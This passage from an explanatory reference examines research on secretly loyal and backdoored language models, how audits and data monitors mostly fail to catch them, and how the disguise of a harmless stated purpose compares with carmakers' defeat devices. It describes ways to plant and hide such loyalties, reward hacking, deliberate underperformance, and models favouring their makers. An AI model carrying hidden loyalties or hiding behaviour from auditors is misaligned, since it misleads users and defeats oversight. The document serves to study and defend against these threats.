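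| Level | What the auditor knew | Scripted techniques, three main models | Petri |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | close to untrained models |
| 2 | Also that some have secret loyalties | 0% | close to untrained models |
| 3 | Level 2, plus what sets the loyalty off | 0% | close to untrained models |
| 4 | Level 2, plus the politician's name | 0–17%, depending on technique and model | close to untrained models |
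| 5 | Both the name and what sets it off | 18% on the 7-billion model | loyal behaviour in 40–50% of conversations |

Knowing what kind of user triggered the loyalty made no difference, while knowing the politician's name helped a little. At level 4, simply asking was the most successful technique on average, revealing the loyalty in 10 to 17 per cent of replies.

Real auditors would probably do worse than these figures suggest, because a model pressed about its secrets often makes some up. Lamerton and Roger counted a reply only if it had the right politician, the right kind of user and the right behaviour, which they could check because they had trained the loyalty themselves. Even an AI judge that knew the correct answer flagged 106 replies of which only 71 were genuine. An auditor without the answer would get a mixture of true and invented confessions and have no easy way to separate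 them.

The level 5 results have a similar problem. Before the extra training, the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of its Petri conversations, more than any of the three loyal models did. It apparently encouraged extremists whoever they supported.

Lamerton and Roger therefore repeated the level 5 audit of the 7-billion-parameter model with four other politicians in place of the favoured one. The scripted techniques brought out loyal behaviour 18 per cent of the time for the favoured politician and 4 to 8 per cent for the others, and three of Petri's four scores also distinguished him from them. When the auditors knew only a politician's name and not what triggers the loyalty, the same comparison using Petri showed no meaningful difference.

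An auditor who doesn't know whom a model is secretly loyal to, or what triggers the loyalty, could test every combination of person and trigger. Banerjee counts about 25 people whose secret influence would be worth checking first. Testing each person with 20 possible triggers gives 500 combinations, and 20 conversations per combination makes 10,000. Lamerton and Roger call such a search prohibitively expensive. A large AI company could probably afford 10,000 automated conversations, but the real trigger might not be among the 20 it tests.

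Petri's results also depend heavily on how researchers set it up. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used it to look for cheating by AI coding agents, scoring the cheating from 1 to 10. When they gave the auditing model a real software project to draw on, which other researchers had found makes tests more realistic, the average score fell from 4.8 to 1.3 for one pair of auditor and target and from 3.9 to 1.8 for another. They did not study loyalties, but their results are a reason not to treat one Petri configuration's failure as final.

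### What monitoring of the training data caught

Lamerton and Roger had more success with the training data than with the finished models. They trained three more versions of the 7-billion model, in which harmful conversations made up 12.5, 6.25 and 3.125 per cent of the data and real conversations between users and a chatbot made up the rest. The loyalty still appeared in 55.5 to 64.5 per cent of the conversations meant to set it off. The scripted techniques found it even less often than before, in at most 3.3 per cent of replies at level 4.

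They then took 100 random conversations from each mixture and asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to rate how concerning each was as training data. In the mixture with the largest harmful share, 5 of the 7 conversations with the highest rating were harmful. The figures were 3 of 5 for the middle share and 1 of 3 for the smallest.

Lamerton and Roger report how many of the top-rated conversations were harmful, but not how many harmful ones the monitor missed. At the three shares, 100 random conversations should contain about 12, 6 and 3 harmful ones, so the monitor would have given its highest rating to roughly a third to a half of them in each case. They argue that a single flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation. That is true if somebody follows it up, but at the smallest share the monitor also gave its highest rating to 2 harmless conversations in 100. At that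 rate, a data set of a million would produce about 20,000 false alarms.

The harmful conversations were also unusually easy to recognise, since they showed an assistant encouraging extremists. The three explanations above would accompany much milder data, such as polite refusals to discuss somebody's scandals. A monitor that rates one conversation at a time would probably miss the bias, which would be visible only across many. Lamerton and Roger warn that more sophisticated attacks may evade data monitoring altogether. Other researchers have found that training on innocent-looking examples can pass on some traits, so Kwon and colleagues think that inspecting the content alone is not enough.

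### Audits for other hidden objectives

In a 2025 Anthropic exercise, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and had four teams look for it without telling them what it was. The objective was a form of *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score in training without doing what the developers wanted. Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

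The teams needed more than conversation with the model to succeed. Lamerton and Roger report that teams had different kinds of access, and that sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into parts people can interpret, could recover the objective. They say direct questioning never worked under realistic conditions, though Kwon and colleagues describe its success as mixed. In another exercise that year, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed in tests.

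AuditBench, published in February 2026, makes this kind of exercise repeatable by replacing the human teams with an AI agent. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 to have 14 hidden behaviours among them and not to confess to them. One behaviour is a secret loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. This is closer to what an insider might want than open encouragement of violence.

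The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. With ordinary chat alone, it identified the hidden behaviour 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58 per cent. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity did less well than the best black-box tools. Success also depended greatly on how the researchers had trained the target. The average ranged from 51.3 per cent for the easiest group to 22.2 per cent for the hardest, where no tool added more than about 2 percentage points to ordinary chat.

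These success rates are also generous, because the agent knew there was something to find and could make 10 guesses. A real auditor who reported 10 suspicions about a model, at most one of them correct, would have trouble persuading a company to act. Sheshadri and colleagues also point out that they planted each behaviour through narrow extra training, which may leave clearer traces than if the behaviour had developed more gradually.

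One of the 14 behaviours shows how an auditor might find favouritism. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The auditing agent rarely noticed this in ordinary chat. It did much better with a tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then tried users from other AI companies, saw the difference, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Uber's Greyball also sorted people by where they worked, but Portland's inspectors had no similar hint about which accounts to compare.

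### The experiment nobody seems to have done

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a harmless rationale makes human or AI reviewers more likely to approve biased training data. Lamerton and Roger gave their monitor each conversation without explaining what the data were for, so no such explanation could have misled it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) is similar in that it asked AI monitors whether to approve a change to a program, but it tested whether models judge their own work too leniently, not whether an explanation sways them.

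Two findings suggest an effect. Milder words softened people's judgements in the psychological experiments, and Slater and colleagues found that AI auditors also respond to descriptions. Giving the auditor records of the target model's earlier behaviour raised the cheating scores sharply, from 1.7 to 6.1 in one case. Most of this increase remained when the auditor received only the summary of a related research paper. An AI reviewer who reads that a data set "protects users from unreliable claims" might similarly look for unreliable claims rather than favouritism. This is a guess, because eliciting behaviour from a model is a different task from approving data.

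The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could prepare batches of sample answers, some fair and some tilted towards one public figure, and show them to reviewers with no explanation, with one of the three explanations, or with a note on who would benefit. If the harmless explanation raised approval of the tilted batches much more than of the fair ones, it would be working as a cover story. If it raised both equally, reviewers would just be more trusting of documented work. The batches should be large enough to show a pattern, because even an alert reviewer can't detect a bias in selection from five answers.

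### The case for doubt

Nobody has publicly shown that a released model has a secret loyalty. The closest example Kwon and colleagues give is Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions. If xAI is right that nobody intended those searches, they don't meet Kwon and colleagues' definition of a secret loyalty.

Technical limits might explain the absence of cases. IAPS judged that current models lack the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme on somebody's behalf, though it thought they might acquire these soon. But the small Qwen models showed that a narrow loyalty doesn't require scheming. However, the three trained on diluted data showed the loyalty in only 3 of 300 Petri conversations, all at level 5, so it would be of little use to an attacker and hard for an auditor to detect. Lamerton and Roger think an attacker with more resources could make the loyalty more reliable.

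The failure to find secretly loyal AI models is weak evidence that none exist, because auditors who didn't know whom a model might be loyal to found nothing even in models that had been given a secret loyalty.

Banerjee takes the threat seriously but thinks defenders have more advantages against an attacker than against a model that developed bad goals by accident. There are few plausible beneficiaries, so auditors can test for loyalty to each by name. An attacker caught once would find it much harder to try again. And a loyalty in one company's model is unlikely to appear in its competitors' models, so a government could have models from several companies check one another's work.

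Banerjee also argues that a company could catch the attacker by monitoring what staff ask its AI researchers to do, since the instructions would have to be specific and close to ordinary language. This argument is the most vulnerable to a cover story. An instruction to prepare cautious answers about allegations against public figures is specific and in plain English, but a monitor would have no reason to flag it. To detect the attack, the monitor would have to compare the instruction with the resulting data.

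The comparison between companies' models is also limited, because it works only while competitors have models good enough to check the leader's. Banerjee thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull ahead of all the others.

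## What the cases share and how a stated purpose can be tested

No company has yet had to explain a secretly loyal AI model, but carmakers, Uber, Boeing, Apple and AI developers have had to explain other functions they hid or only partly described.

| Software | Stated purpose | What the trigger responded to | Who knew | Was the purpose real? | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audi's acoustic function | Noise, by its name; engine protection, to the KBA | Temperatures and air pressure at the start, then engine revolutions | Audi and Bosch staff | Partly: the start was quieter | US state lawsuits, then the KBA's inquiry |
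| Volkswagen's version of it | Noise, by its name; driving patterns, to regulators | Start conditions, then distance against time, later also steering | Volkswagen and IAV staff; Bosch staff, according to lawsuits | No, though the name had a real origin | Road tests by West Virginia University |
| Thermal windows | Engine protection | Outside temperature and altitude | Carmakers; the KBA, for Volkswagen's update | Largely, but courts often rejected it as a legal excuse | Lawsuits by owners and an environmental group |
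| Fiat 500X | None; the maker denied detecting tests | Time since the start and fuel used | Bosch and presumably Fiat Chrysler staff | No purpose to check | An environmental group's measurements, then researchers who read the code |
| Uber's Greyball | Preventing fraud and protecting drivers | Tags that staff put on accounts | At least 50 people at Uber | Yes elsewhere, not in Portland | Employees who spoke to a newspaper |
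| Boeing's MCAS | Smoother handling, as an addition to speed trim | Wing angle and speed | Boeing and parts of the FAA, but not pilots | Yes | A fatal crash |
| Apple's iPhone slowdown | Preventing sudden shutdowns | Battery condition | Apple | Yes | Owners' speed measurements |
| Grok's February 2025 instruction | None beyond an employee's wish to help | Sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation | An employee and perhaps a reviewer | No harmless purpose fits | Users who asked Grok for its instructions |
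| Fable 5's hidden limit | Not speeding up the building of dangerous models | Requests about developing advanced language models | Anthropic and readers of its system card | Plausibly, but it also suited Anthropic's business | Anthropic's own system card |

Most of these explanations started from something true. Volkswagen took its label from software that did quieten an engine, MCAS was technically part of the speed trim system, and Uber did face fraudsters.

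The companies had to satisfy different people with their explanations. Audi stretched a legal exception for engine protection to cover a ticking injector, while Uber stretched its own category of people who violate the terms of service to cover city inspectors. An AI developer is in a position closer to Uber's, since it mostly writes its own policies on what counts as abuse or a sensitive topic.

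Official approval procedures uncovered none of these functions. They usually came to light when somebody compared the software's behaviour in two situations, such as on the road and in the laboratory or on two versions of iOS, or when somebody inside the company revealed them. Only Anthropic disclosed its function unprompted.

### Five questions for a stated purpose

The five questions below are this reference's own synthesis from the cases. No court or regulator uses them as a set.

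1. Does the trigger follow the purpose or the observer? Software that protects an engine from cold should respond to cold. A condition that matches an inspector's schedule or workplace suggests that the software is there for the inspector.
2. Does the function act when the purpose is present and no one is checking? A fraud filter should also stop fraudsters in cities where no official is using the app.
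3. Was a less harmful means available? A company may have rejected one because of its cost, but then cost is part of the explanation.
4. Is the description the same for staff, regulators and users? Users may need simpler words, but the purpose should not change with the listener.
5. Do records show on whom the company used it?

Volkswagen's solicitors explained the software partly by drivers' comfort. That explanation fails the first question, because the distance curves follow the test. But the comfort was real, and owners got the quieter setting on most drives, when nobody was testing the car. The explanation fails only for an owner who sets off on a mild morning and drives at the pace of the test. That owner would presumably like a quiet engine too, but doesn't get one. Volkswagen had also considered the urea systems that competitors used, if Maryland is right. Engineers called the software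 cycle-beating among themselves, while the company described it to customers as an improvement. Volkswagen used the software on every car that contained it, and the stored curves show which tests it was meant to recognise.

Uber's explanation for Greyball holds up better. The tool probably did block real fraudsters on days when no inspector was near, and only some of the signs Uber used, such as a police credit union card, singled out officials. But Uber could have closed the inspectors' accounts openly, and it described the tool differently to different audiences. The list of tagged accounts settled the matter for Portland, because nearly all of them belonged to officials.

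Fable 5's hidden limit responded to the subject of a request, which fits both Anthropic's stated safety reason and a wish to hold back competitors. As far as outsiders know, it applied to everyone who raised those subjects, whether or not they were testing the model. This behaviour counts in Anthropic's favour but does not show whether its motive was safety or business. Anthropic does worse on its choice of means, since it soon replaced the hidden limit with a visible one. Its system card described the measure, but users were not told when an answer had been weakened, and outsiders have no record of whose requests it weakened.

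The questions about behaviour will not reveal an undisclosed purpose if a partly true stated purpose calls for the same trigger. MCAS would also pass those questions, and would fail only on the description that Boeing gave the FAA staff who set the pilots' training. For dual-purpose functions, the company therefore holds most of the useful evidence, namely design alternatives, internal descriptions and records of use.

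A bad answer isn't proof of deceit either. Engineers in a hurry overlook better designs, and a notice to phone owners has to be less technical than a memo to programmers. The answers matter most when the trigger makes no sense for the stated purpose, as with the distance curves, or when the records show a target that the purpose doesn't explain.

### What reading the code adds

An outside test can show that a machine behaves differently in two situations, but the maker can still suggest reasons for the difference, as Volkswagen did for more than a year after the road tests. The code can show which condition causes it.

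Contag and colleagues wrote a program called CurveDiff to find Volkswagen's condition automatically in *firmware images*, the files that hold a control unit's complete software. CurveDiff relied on a standard routine in Bosch's software that looks up a value on a stored curve. Because the control unit uses this routine for many ordinary purposes, CurveDiff searched for pairs of lookups that both took the time since the engine started as input, used different curves, and fed a comparison that checked whether the distance driven lay between their results. It did not use Bosch's names for anything, so a label such as "acoustic condition" could not affect what it found.

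CurveDiff then extracted each pair of curves and compared it with published emissions tests. The test schedules give speeds, so it calculated distances from them. It ignored the last tenth of each test, because some curves end the clean setting slightly before the test finishes, when the change would hardly affect the measurement. It also detected pairs that the carmaker had disabled.

In their 2017 paper, Contag and colleagues identified 406 potential defeat devices. The introduction gives the number of firmware images analysed as 926, but the evaluation gives 924, because 20 of the 963 images they tried took too long and 19 could not be processed. The 406 are 44 per cent of the 924 images.

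The word "potential" matters because 73 of the 406 images contained the mechanism with every test profile switched off, so a search for the mechanism alone would have flagged too many cars. The other 333 had at least one profile in use. The researchers also checked whether the acoustic condition affected the exhaust. In 268 images it could influence how much exhaust the engine recirculated, and in 247 of these the stored settings confirmed that it did. Checking an image took less than two minutes on average, which the researchers estimated was at most a hundredth of the time a laboratory test needs.

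Kirill Levchenko, one of the paper's authors, said in UC San Diego's *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to Cheat Emissions Tests* that "dynamometer testing is just not enough anymore". He is right about tests that follow a public schedule, but measurement can also be designed to catch cheating. *VW defeat devices*, from the research group International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), describes a seven-step method that looks for improper settings through vehicle tests alone. Trials on two Mercedes C-Class cars revealed inconsistent emission control and potential triggers. Measurement can also show how much NOx leaves the exhaust, while CurveDiff's code analysis could show only that a setting changed.

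CurveDiff could find only the kind of defeat device that its authors already understood. It would miss Fiat's timer and any software that compared speed or torque, rather than distance, with the test. It also examined each section of a program separately, so a maker could escape it by spreading the comparison over several sections. People still have to find new designs by hand, as Felix Domke, who co-wrote the paper, did for dozens of engine programs. In a 2025 talk, Domke and Burger reported that the "interesting logic" he found turned out more often than not to be what they jokingly call a "court-approved" defeat device. Some of it did not, which is a reason to ask for the maker's explanation before drawing a conclusion from odd code.

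### Why a trained model has no condition to read

Bosch could print a diagram of the acoustic condition because its programmers had designed it as a separate block. Nobody designs the parts of a language model that way. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the answers are good, and a preference for one politician would be spread among numbers also used for grammar and geography. The model would contain no separate comparison or stored curve that someone could have described in a manual.

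IAPS makes the same contrast between explicit instructions and learned behaviour, and warns that poisoned training examples can bias a model while leaving "no obvious fingerprints" in it. It cites Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights.

Researchers can sometimes recover a fixed trigger phrase. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a statistic calculated from the weights alone, without running the model. In tests on two small models, it correctly identified part of the trigger phrase for all 14 ordinary backdoors. This method is the closest equivalent to CurveDiff for a neural network, and it has a similar weakness, since backdoors adapted to it could defeat its rule for picking the phrase. In all eight models with one such kind of backdoor, the weights still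 carried the trigger, but the rule no longer ranked it first overall.

A secret loyalty may have no trigger phrase to recover. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* notes that the activating condition can range from a narrow trigger to a context that the model judges for itself. In Lamerton and Roger's experiments, a model needed fewer than 900 examples to learn to answer "I'm getting fed up with this sunset" with a declaration of love for the politician, while the loyalty took the full set of about 60,000.

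Sampling a model's output doesn't replace a search of its code. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model with a backdoor, a hidden reaction to people obsessed with Harry Potter. The researchers let the model write 512 texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. A score based on a comparison with another model made that text stand out, but the text would not have triggered the backdoor.

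### Paired prompts and training records

An auditor who has no condition to read in the code can fall back on paired prompts, which repeat the same question and change only the person or company named.

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked models how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years, varying which company the user mentioned possibly investing in. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, their own maker. GPT models showed no difference, and Gemini leaned slightly against Google. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed a similar bias when the company appeared only as a tag in a quoted tweet, which counts against the explanation that the mention of an investment could reasonably have made the models think about that company's prospects.

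Another of their tests shows how harmless a single answer can look. A user with an interesting job had a better-paid but duller offer, and asked for research papers relevant to the choice. When the offer came from Anthropic, 50 per cent of Claude Fable 5's answers cited a paper on how employees can make a job more meaningful, compared with 15 per cent when the user would be leaving Anthropic. The paper is real and relevant to the decision, so a user who saw only one answer would have no reason to object. Fable 5 mentioned a possible conflict of interest in more than half of its answers when Anthropic was making the offer, while the other models almost never did. Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude first and warn against using the results to rank models.

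Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, ran a larger, preregistered comparison. They asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 damaging news stories about those companies, using 25 kinds of question, and had other AI models score how favourable the answers were. Four companies' models gave more favourable answers about their own maker than the general pattern of answers would predict. On a scale where 1 would mean complete partiality, xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no such effect.

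Finke and Casper say that their data cannot show why the bias exists. A company may have caused it deliberately or by accident, for example by training on its employees' own writing, or the model may have developed it independently. As possible evidence of intent, they quote Anthropic's published principles for Claude, in which the company asks Claude to be cautious about harm to its reputation. But that passage concerns harm caused by Claude's own actions, which is an ordinary concern for a company. If a model also learned from it to play down bad news, the stated purpose would be true, but the effect would still favour the company.

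An auditor could narrow the causes with a second substitution, changing the model's supposed identity as well as the name in the question. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that models preferred whichever company they were told had made them. When told they were an invented model called Kingo, they favoured its maker, which was also invented. If the favour changes with the identity, it probably comes from how the model identifies itself. Favour that stays with one person would be much more suspicious. The first kind is still a bias for ordinary users, because deployed models are usually told who made them.

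Paired prompts work only if the auditor includes the right name and the right situation, and audits of deliberately loyal models have mostly failed without both. Auditors can find them in the training data. Lamerton and Roger's data included conversations in which an extremist wanted to help a different politician and the model refused. When they left out these and the other contrasting examples, a model with 7 billion weights also encouraged supporters of other politicians in 19 of 100 test conversations, though they think the true figure may be nearer 13. When they included the contrasting examples, the model did this in none of the test conversations.

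An attacker who wants a model to favor only one person therefore has a reason to name that person in the training data, alongside similar people who get the opposite treatment. A reviewer could group the examples by request and compare the answers for each person named. This might uncover a pattern as revealing as Volkswagen's distance curves, unless the attacker had passed on the preference through examples that never mention the person.

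Change records show who added a set of examples, when, and what reason they gave at the time, none of which can be seen in prompts or data. IAPS recommends logs that nobody can alter afterwards. For hidden limits on users, the equivalent is a log of each time the limit was applied and at whose request. Portland eventually obtained this kind of list from Uber. The reason needs to be logged before anyone outside asks for it, as Boeing's was in its 2013 notes on how to describe MCAS.
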